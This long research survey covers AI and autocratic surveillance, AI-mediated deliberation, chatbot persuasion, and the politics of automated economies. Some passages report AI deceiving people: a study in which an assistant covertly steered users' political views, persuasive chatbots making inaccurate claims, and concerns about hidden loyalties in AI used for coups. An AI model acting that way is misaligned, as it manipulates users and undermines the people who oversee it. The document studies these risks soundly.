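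Police contracts also tripled the likelihood that a company would begin to export, though only about 1 per cent of the companies with such contracts sold abroad between 2014 and 2021. Competitors without contracts did not seem to suffer. But the researchers studied only facial recognition companies, so they could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

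Autocracies have an incentive to encourage invention in surveillance software. Unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts lead to better software, and the software reduces unrest. This cycle could give an autocracy an advantage in the kinds of AI that are useful for repression. It may still be worse at inventing other things, since economists have often argued that autocracies discourage invention because a ruler can seize whatever an inventor earns.

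### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

A ruler who doesn't know who his most determined opponents are can try to keep everybody else content with pensions, clinics and farm support. Political scientists call this co-optation. Suppose a county's discontented residents will protest only if one of 50 organisers leads them. The government could spend 10 million yuan on services that keep the other residents at home, or 1 million on arresting the 50, but it can arrest them only if it knows who they are. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance gives governments this information and so encourages them to replace welfare with arrests.

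Xu tested the argument on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China built in phases. The first phase, completed in 2005, connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a petitioner on a police list books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who can stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, starting with about 660 pilot counties in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

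Because the phases reached different places at different times, Xu could compare how counties changed before and after they got each system.

| Outcome | System | Difference from counties without it |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | Databases and identity checks | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Welfare spending | Databases and identity checks | About 31 million yuan lower per county |
| Known political arrests | Street cameras | About 0.1 more per county per year |
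| Hospital beds | Street cameras | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain production | Street cameras | About 5% lower |
| Pupils in school | Street cameras | No clear difference |

The range for security spending comes from two statistical methods that tend to err in opposite directions, so the true figure probably lies between their estimates. The increase in arrests was one extra arrest a year for every ten counties. The average was 0.13 per county, so arrests nearly doubled. The increase remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where political arrests are most common.

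Welfare spending rose almost everywhere, but it rose less in counties with the new system. Xu considered whether these counties had moved money from welfare to the police. That can't explain all of the difference, because the combined shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending.

The evidence on spending has a weakness. Xu identified the prefectures that finished the first phase early from a list of about 40 that the Ministry of Public Security had praised. Their police may have been unusually ambitious and might have obtained larger budgets anyway. This is less likely because spending in these prefectures and the others had followed similar paths before 2006. The evidence on arrests is better because the pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across the provinces and past arrests did not predict which counties were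 chosen.

By 2017 the difference in arrests had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents they wanted, or that people had learned to avoid detection. The first explanation would mean that surveillance had succeeded, while the second would mean that its benefits to the ruler may last only a few years.

Xu found that surveillance changed how local governments treated people, but didn't measure whether it reduced protests or helped the party stay in power. The results also suggest that surveillance harms people who would never protest, since a government that can find its few dangerous opponents has less reason to look after everyone else.

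### How many mistakes a ruler can afford

A model that reads everyone's messages would flag many innocent people, especially if the police are looking only for organisers, because there are so few of them. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 protest organisers, and the government has a detector that correctly classifies 99 per cent of organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else.

| | Organisers | Everyone else |
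|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 99,990 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,010 |

Only about one in 100 people on the list is an organiser.

Although the detector is wrong about almost everyone it flags, it would still help an autocrat by making the search for organisers nearly a hundred times shorter. To find 990 organisers, his police would have to examine about 101,000 people instead of 9.9 million.

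Whether the autocrat minds the mistakes depends on what he does to the people on the list. If he only stops them from buying train tickets to the capital before an important anniversary, most of the innocent will suffer some inconvenience and may never learn why. If he imprisons them all, he will lock up 1 per cent of the population. If each prisoner has ten close friends and relatives, up to a million people would then have a new reason to hate him, and some would become organisers.

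He could also check the list before acting. If a second detector were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would cut the list to 980 organisers and 1,000 other people. But the mistakes would probably be related. Both detectors might flag a student who reads foreign news and travels often, especially if they were trained on the same police records. Human investigators could correct some of these errors, which may be one reason Chinese police hired more desk officers after buying facial recognition.

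The ten organisers the detector misses might worry the ruler more than the 100,000 innocent people it flags. Organisers who leave their phones at home and avoid one another online are the hardest to detect, so they are likely to be among the ten, and they may also be the best at organising. Ten capable people can start a protest if enough others are ready to join, so a detector that performs well on average could still fail when the ruler most needs it.

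### Fewer protests or longer rule

To learn whether machine surveillance helps regimes last longer, researchers have to compare many countries, because China's government has not fallen and so offers no comparison. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, studied dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They measured digital repression (the use of information technology to watch, censor, deter or punish opponents) by combining six expert judgements from a project linked to V-Dem. These cover the monitoring, censorship and shutdown of social media, the filtering and shutdown of the internet, and whether the state runs its own social media platforms. The index therefore covers much more than AI, and a government can score highly with crude methods.

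The table shows what happened when the index rose by one point, which is slightly more than one standard deviation.

| In a given year | Average risk | Same regime over time | More repressive regimes against less repressive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one protest | 58% | 4 to 6 points lower | Also lower |
| Collapse of the regime | 3.7% | Close to zero | About 1.3 points lower |

The results for protests are fairly consistent. When a dictatorship increased its digital repression, protests became less likely the next year, and there were about 6 to 10 per cent fewer of them. After a fraudulent election in Cambodia in 2013, for example, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, and gave itself more control over telecommunications companies. Anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used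 violence against the protesters, so digital repression can't explain the whole decline.

Dictatorships with more digital repression collapsed less often, but when a particular dictatorship increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse did not clearly change. The difference between regimes could have other causes, since a rich, well-organised dictatorship can afford better censorship and is also harder to overthrow. Frantz and colleagues allowed for income and several other factors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they used other standard methods.

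If digital repression caused the entire difference, the effect would be important. Cutting the yearly risk of collapse from 3.7 to 2.4 per cent would raise a dictatorship's chance of surviving ten years from 69 to 78 per cent. But the size of the estimate is a reason to doubt that the difference is entirely causal. Protests brought down 23 per cent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, so preventing all of these overthrows, and nothing else, would reduce the yearly risk only to about 2.8 per cent. Either digital repression also protected rulers in other ways, perhaps by preventing the protests that forced some of them to hold elections, or the more repressive regimes were already more stable.

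The lack of a clear effect within regimes doesn't show that there is none, because only 41 dictatorships collapsed in the period, too few to detect a modest change in risk. Protests threaten dictators more than they used to. Between 1946 and 2000, coups removed about a third of the regimes that fell and protests removed 16 per cent. Since then, coups have accounted for about 9 per cent. If this continues, a tool that prevents protests will become more valuable to dictators.

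Even so, digital repression can fail badly. Tunisia's government had the third-highest average score in the study, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. Iran also scored near the top and had protests every year from 2000 to 2017, but its government survived them all.

Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killings increased when digital repression did, so dictators were not using it in place of violence. In Egypt, attackers installed software on dissidents' phones that could read their files and track their movements, and the authorities arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. Surveillance can make violence more precise without making it less common. This fits Xu's finding that surveillance increased political arrests.

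### What follows when countries buy surveillance

Most governments can't build these systems themselves, but they can buy them. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also studied facial recognition in China, used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 sales, and the United States was second with 215.

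Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy made 18 purchases of this technology, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5, partly because democracies are richer. China, however, made more sales to the average autocracy or weak democracy than to the average mature democracy.

Beraja and colleagues compared exports of surveillance AI with exports of other advanced products, such as robots and genetic technology, to separate the effect of a buyer's politics from the effects of its wealth and distance. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to the pattern for those other products. American exports showed no such difference. American companies might not disclose sales to dictators, which would hide a similar pattern, but leaving out the United States did not much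 change the comparison between China and the rest of the world.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and they did not buy more of China's other advanced products in those years. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way. Autocracies and weak democracies therefore seem to have wanted the technology for political control, but we can't tell from the purchases whether it worked.

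In the same years, elections in the buyer countries became less fair according to the researchers' measure, which covers harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and the presence of election monitors. The purchases may not have caused this decline, because fear may lead a government both to buy cameras and to harass the opposition. Better evidence would come from countries that acquired the technology for an unrelated reason, such as the offer of a cheap loan.

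Mature democracies that imported Chinese systems had no comparable decline in their elections. This supports the view that the effects of surveillance depend on institutions, but it could also mean that they bought the systems for different purposes, such as managing traffic. The export study shows that insecure governments seek out the technology, but not that it reduced protests or kept those governments in power longer.

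### Language models and chatbots

The data in these studies end between 2017 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The researchers measured the effects of cameras, databases and internet controls, so their estimates may not apply to systems that can read text. Sania and colleagues' six-country comparison is newer, but it did not measure effects on protest.

People who work with China's security services have shown interest in language models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales descriptions for a tool meant to search social media for posts about protests in Western countries. The users wrote that the tool's reports went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. This is evidence of demand, but sellers have a reason to exaggerate what a product can do and who uses it.

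China also regulates what chatbots tell people. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines state power. When a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

A user who gets a refusal at least learns that the subject is forbidden and, if curious, can look elsewhere. If a fluent answer left out the killings, the omission would be harder to notice. Yang and Roberts found that software trained on censored text picks up official attitudes, so governments can encourage such answers without ordering them.

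The effect of slanted answers on a government's survival is much harder to estimate than the effect of cameras. A researcher would have to show that the answers changed people's opinions, that the new opinions kept some of them from protesting, and that their protests would have endangered the government. Each step is plausible, but the combined effect could be very small.

### Surveillance and shutdowns in Iran

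Iran has used both targeted surveillance and complete shutdowns. In April 2023, its police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who appeared in public without a headscarf and send them warnings by text message. The announcement followed months of protests over the death in custody of Mahsa Amini, whom the morality police had arrested over her clothing. Many women continued to go out with their hair uncovered. Identifying people is of limited use when so many break a rule openly that the police can't punish them all.

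A government can shut down the internet without any information about individuals. Iran's government cut off the internet across the country during protests in November 2019 and again on 8 January 2026, after protests over the collapse of the currency had spread nationwide. An analysis from CFR, an American think tank, cites the scholars Nils Weidmann and Espen Rød, who call governments' control of the internet "highly asymmetrical". A government can switch off a network that protesters depend on, and they usually can't restore it.

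A government that shuts down the internet gives up much of its own surveillance, because people can no longer send messages that the police could read. The shutdown also stops ordinary business. A ruler who could reliably find organisers in advance would seldom need one. Iran's shutdowns therefore suggest that its surveillance had failed to prevent large protests, even if it helped the police find participants afterwards.

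We also can't conclude that the shutdowns ended the protests. Security forces killed hundreds of people in November 2019 and thousands in January 2026, while the internet was down. The shutdowns made it harder for protesters to organise and to show the killings to the rest of the world, but fear of being shot may have been enough to clear the streets.

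## Whether AI in citizens' hands changes political outcomes

Citizens have used chatbots for only a few years, so the internet is the best precedent for their political effect. Around 2010, political scientists began to call the internet "liberation technology", because it gave people news their governments did not control and a cheap way to organise. Soon afterwards, protesters who had organised partly on Facebook overthrew the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt.

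### What mobile internet did to governments

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, measured how confidence in government changed as 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing and video, spread. They combined maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Networks reached different regions of a country at different times, so they could compare regions before and after 3G arrived.

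In the average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access over the decade. That lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change.

Phone companies might have built 3G networks first in places that were turning against the government anyway. To account for this, Guriev and colleagues used regional differences in how often lightning strikes. Strikes cause power surges that make networks more expensive to run, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with more lightning, for reasons unrelated to politics. This method gave the same result.

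Part of the effect came from people learning how corrupt their government was. When a corruption scandal broke, people in regions with 3G became more likely to think their government corrupt than people in regions without it. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, 3G made governments more popular. 3G had no effect where the government censored the internet.

The researchers also studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. They found that a decade of 3G expansion reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in the average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Mobile internet therefore changed election results, but it is less clear whether it made government more open, because populist parties differ in how far they respect courts and the press once they win.

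### Protests that win less often

Protest movements have done worse since the internet spread. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth keeps a record of mass campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent did after 2010. About 8 per cent of violent campaigns succeeded after 2010. In 2022 The New York Times used Chenoweth's data to put the success rate of the newest nonviolent campaigns at about one in six, although this covers only a short period.

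The number of victories fell less than the success rate, because people started more nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s than in any earlier decade. Social media may have contributed to both the lower success rate and the larger number of campaigns by making it easy to start a campaign before anyone has built an organisation. Chenoweth found that average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Campaigns also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which take longer to prepare and harm a government more.

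Governments also learned to watch and disrupt protesters online, so the internet's effect on protest probably changed over time. AI could likewise give citizens an early advantage that disappears once governments adapt. The trend does not prove that the internet caused the failures, since autocrats also learned from each other's mistakes in other ways.

### A machine that drafts compromises

Citizens can also use AI to settle disagreements among themselves. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes the problem as a trilemma, an idea from the political scientist James Fishkin. Voting includes everyone and counts them equally, but doesn't require anyone to think hard about the question. A citizens' assembly gives its members equal time to think, but has room for only a few people. An open online forum lets many people discuss an issue, but organised groups can dominate it.

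At Google DeepMind, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator that might ease this conflict (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group of about five writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system then simulates an election using these predicted rankings. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

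In one experiment, 75 groups compared an AI's statements with a human mediator's and preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators could earn a bonus for good statements but were not professionals, so the result does not show that AI would beat an experienced negotiator.

The machine also increased agreement within groups, by about eight points across three sets of participants. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a group, so a group split four to one scores 60. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

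The AI mediator took account of minority views in producing agreement. Minorities averaged 29 per cent of a group, and the machine's revised statements gave their views a weight of about 36 per cent. The results also held in a virtual assembly of 200 people who resembled the British population. After discussion, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. The machine cannot check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs may agree on a false statement.

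A later test of a different method, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), was less encouraging. In groups of three, 879 people discussed how to divide real money between charities, and a language model guided some of the live conversations. The model did not significantly improve agreement. Participants preferred discussions with the model and said it made them more inclusive, but quiet members did not contribute more. The model also measurably steered the discussions. People's satisfaction with an AI mediator is therefore poor evidence that it has given them an equal voice.

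Some people may also avoid discussions that AI helps to run. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join such discussions, especially if they already distrusted AI. If sceptics stay away from a consultation, any agreement it reports will have been reached without them.

### What Taiwan did with its consultations

The participants in Tessler and colleagues' experiments could all agree without any law changing, but in Taiwan, online consultation sometimes led to new rules. Volunteer programmers started the vTaiwan project after students occupied the legislature in 2014 to protest against a trade agreement with China. The project used Polis, the website for finding statements that otherwise opposed groups support.

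Its best-known case concerned Uber. In 2015, taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers were at first split into two hostile camps, but most supported requiring insurance and proper registration. The government wrote these requirements into new regulations in 2016. Uber briefly left Taiwan the next year, then came back and worked with licensed companies.

By 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and its supporters said that about 80 per cent of them, or roughly 21, had led to "decisive government action". But officials helped to choose the issues, so they could avoid questions on which they did not want advice, and they were not bound by the results. "Action" also included steps other than passing a law. Nobody knows how many of the 21 decisions would have been different without the consultation. The government used vTaiwan much less after 2018, which suggests that vTaiwan's influence depended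 on a few sympathetic ministers.

AI had little to do with these early successes. Polis relied on statistical methods that are decades old, and human volunteers ran the meetings. Taiwan gave AI a larger role in March 2024, when software managed small-group video discussions about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. The digital ministry had sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chosen 447 people to take part. That July, the legislature passed a law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements.

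This is one of the clearest cases of an AI-assisted discussion that came shortly before a national law. But few people other than the fraudsters favoured the advertisements, and the government already wanted to act. The discussion may have helped ministers resist pressure from the platforms, but it did not force them to do something they opposed.

### How persuasive chatbots are

Citizens who want to change policy against their rulers' wishes usually have to persuade other citizens first. Two studies in Science and Nature in December 2025 tested how well AI can persuade people.

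*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a study that recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

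Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a system to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A campaign group with little money or a foreign intelligence agency could therefore have a very persuasive chatbot.

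The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the settings that the researchers predicted would persuade most, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because a model instructed to invent information made more of them without changing more minds. More likely, a model that has to supply many facts includes more doubtful ones.

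The Nature study, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, concerned real elections. More than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbot moved people 2 to 3 points towards its candidate on a scale from 0 to 100, more than the average political advertisement does. In Canada and Poland, the effect was often about 10 points, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans already knew a great deal about both candidates. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims in every country studied, even though the researchers had told them to stay factual.

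A changed opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in Britain to talk with AI about real petitions, which they could then sign with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Facts were the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. AI may therefore be more useful to an activist for getting supporters to act than for converting opponents, though this may not hold for actions that take far more courage than signing a petition, such as joining an illegal march.

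AI was also more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared it with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After coaching, the debaters matched AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as they did.

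Most of the effect faded. When the researchers recontacted participants after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues' effect had shrunk to about a third after one month. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could still affect the vote, but one a year earlier would probably do little.

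### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided them into groups. For one group, the assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

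The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the open method would have moved the vote by about 21 percentage points and the hidden one by about 1, though the 1-point estimate could easily be due to chance.

The hidden method failed partly because the assistant seldom had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news to create openings. But users who were likely to encounter the argument more often did not change their minds more. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

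A method's effect on an election depends on how many people it reaches and how strongly it moves them. This hypothetical comparison takes its effects from Velez and colleagues and assumes the share of people each method reaches.

| | Voters reached | Shift among them | Change in the total vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign persuades people to talk with its chatbot | 1% | 21 points | 0.21 points |
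| A company hides an argument in a popular assistant | 30% | 1 point | 0.30 points |

The weak method, which only the company that runs the assistant can use, changes more votes because it reaches thirty times as many people. Citizens' groups have persuasive software but lack the company's audience. If their opponents use equally good software, much of the remaining effect may cancel out. Both methods would also have smaller effects in a presidential election, because most voters have firmer opinions about the candidates than about basic income.

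### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Some voters consulted AI on their own. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 21 per cent of adults said they had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). But election questions are a tiny part of what people ask AI. In Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September, cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent, or some 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Both findings can be true, because someone who asks a chatbot hundreds of questions a year may ask only one about the election.

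NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of the chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

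Someone given the wrong deadline can lose the chance to vote, and a new voter is less likely to spot the mistake. But the test counted only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether chatbots lowered turnout overall. They may also have helped people who would otherwise have found no information.

### How Nepal chose an interim leader

In Nepal, young people who organised online brought down a government in two days. On 4 September 2025, the government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the state. The ban angered Nepalis, many of whose families use such apps to talk to relatives working abroad. Videos of politicians' children on expensive holidays were already spreading on TikTok, which had registered and stayed online. On 8 September, police killed 19 protesters. The next day, crowds set fire to the parliament building and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

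The protesters had no leader who could negotiate for them. More than 100,000 people had joined a discussion group on the chat service Discord, where members debated on 10 September who should lead an interim government. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won about half of the 7,713 votes in an online poll. After talks between the president, the army chief and protest representatives, she took office on 12 September with a mandate to hold elections the following March.

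The poll gave the movement a candidate, but its voters amounted to only about 0.03 per cent of Nepal's population, and nobody checked their identity or whether they lived in the country. Karki became prime minister because the president appointed her and the army accepted the appointment.

AI was not essential to any of this. Discord carried messages and counted votes, which chat services could do long before language models. TikTok's recommendation software, which uses machine learning, probably helped the videos spread, but it is an ordinary part of social media. Some protesters may have used chatbots to write posts, but the uprising would probably have gone much the same way without chatbots. Nepal is therefore not evidence about AI, but it is evidence that citizens can still use the internet to remove a government, despite the poor record of recent protests.

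### From changed opinions to changed power

A lasting shift of power would mean that citizens could repeatedly remove rulers or change policies they previously could not. None of the AI experiments measured this. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement, and the persuasion studies measured opinions, petition signatures and donations. Even the longest follow-up, after ten months, measured only opinions.

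Guriev and colleagues came closest to showing that a technology in citizens' hands changes political outcomes. They found that governing parties lost votes as 3G spread across many countries over a decade. They could measure this because 3G reached some regions years before others. A chatbot usually becomes available to a whole country on the same day, so researchers can't compare regions that have it with similar regions that don't.

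A fair test is more feasible in local government. A city could randomly choose which planning disputes go through an AI-mediated consultation, then check several years later whether its decisions followed residents' wishes more often in those disputes than in the others. Researchers would also need to record what happened when residents wanted something the council opposed, because a consultation that changed only the decisions officials didn't care about would not give residents more power.

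## Whether rulers need the public once work and force are automated

Even people without a vote have some power over a government that needs their work, their taxes and their service in its army and police. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect people to lose this power if AI can do nearly every job more cheaply than a person.

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can help decide who stays in power, through votes or revolts. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools and running fair courts, because educated people with secure property earn more. If machines earn the money, a new school brings in no revenue. Drago and Laine accept the objection that parents will always want human teachers, but think governments will no longer have a reason to pay for the schools.

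The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its offices and guard its wells.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar loss of influence that could happen without anyone planning it. People influence a state by voting and also by working for it, because officials and soldiers can refuse unjust orders. If each department replaces its staff with software to save money, that second influence shrinks. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss could become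 permanent and even lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He thinks AI might instead create great abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a faster route, a coup. Like Amodei, they fear that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation a coup has always needed. They also fear that someone could build hidden loyalties into systems the state relies on, and that a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself. They recommend independent audits, wider access to the best systems, and rules that stop AI from helping anyone seize power illegally.

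This argument matters most for established democracies, because the cost of a coup helps protect them in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that a government racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would probably work fast and in secret. Whoever controlled the superintelligence would have more power at home than the usual checks and balances could contain.

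### States that live on oil

Every state so far has needed its people's work, but some can almost do without their taxes. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for one that relies on income such as oil revenue. If the argument about leverage is right, these states should be less democratic than others with similar incomes.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared oil exports as a share of the economy with democracy on a scale from 0 to 10, allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and each state's earlier level of democracy. Oil dependence at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 if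 income per head had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

He found some support for three explanations: oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and growth based on oil does not bring the social changes that usually accompany democracy. Exports of food and other farm products did not reduce democracy. Farming employs many people, and most of the income goes to private producers, so this result fits the idea that rulers become less accountable when they receive money that takes little labour to produce.

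But rich oil states differ from other countries in many ways. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo made the same kind of comparison in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They found that resources did not generally prevent democracy, and judged that 45 of 53 resource-dependent states had benefited or been unaffected.

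Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the rate was more than twice as high in countries without much oil. It was five times as high when the threshold for counting as an oil producer was raised from $100 to $500 of oil per person a year.

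They also objected to the count of 53 states. Most of those states had become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil had improved much more, so the oil states' progress could not show that oil was harmless.

Some evidence comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* followed 36 countries and found that, 15 years after production peaked, the average democracy score had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that also found that oil reduces democracy. He notes that no country with a high oil income became a lasting democracy between 1960 and 2006.

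Some countries with less oil per person are exceptions. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point to Indonesia and Mexico, major producers that became democratic at the end of the twentieth century. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it.

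Together, these studies make it likely that oil helps autocrats stay in power, provided the government gets the money. That condition supports Goldstein and Salib's objection to the comparison with oil states, because private companies own most AI. But a government that left the profits with those companies might still come to depend more on a few large taxpayers than on the public, and the companies could use that dependence to influence it.

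### Democracy before the windfall

Norway found large oil fields in 1969, when it already had a capable civil service, a free press and more than sixty years of stable democracy. It put its oil revenue into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and remained one of the world's most democratic countries.

Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere by comparing each of 12 countries that had discovered oil with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not. Most of the 12 were less democratic in the long run than their comparison group, but those that had been highly democratic before the discovery were not.

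This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there are so few cases. Ross reports that some studies of existing democracies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no effect, and some find that it endangers the poorer ones. Within Brazil, Argentina and the United States, windfalls tended to keep elected local officials in office longer. Oil arguably helped to finance decades of democracy in Venezuela, but that democracy broke down under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro, who controlled the state oil company.

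A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that two of its examples, Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, differ in too many ways to show that Norway did better because of its good institutions. Norway is also a limited precedent for the end of paid work. Its democracy survived an oil windfall, but oil provides only about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, so the state still depends heavily on people who work and spend.

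The Gulf monarchies are closer to that situation. They were not democracies when the oil money arrived, and their rulers gave citizens services and public jobs instead of power. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies, and in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. These economies could not run without foreign workers as a group, but the workers have no political rights and little leverage, because the government can deport anyone who causes trouble and easily recruit someone else.

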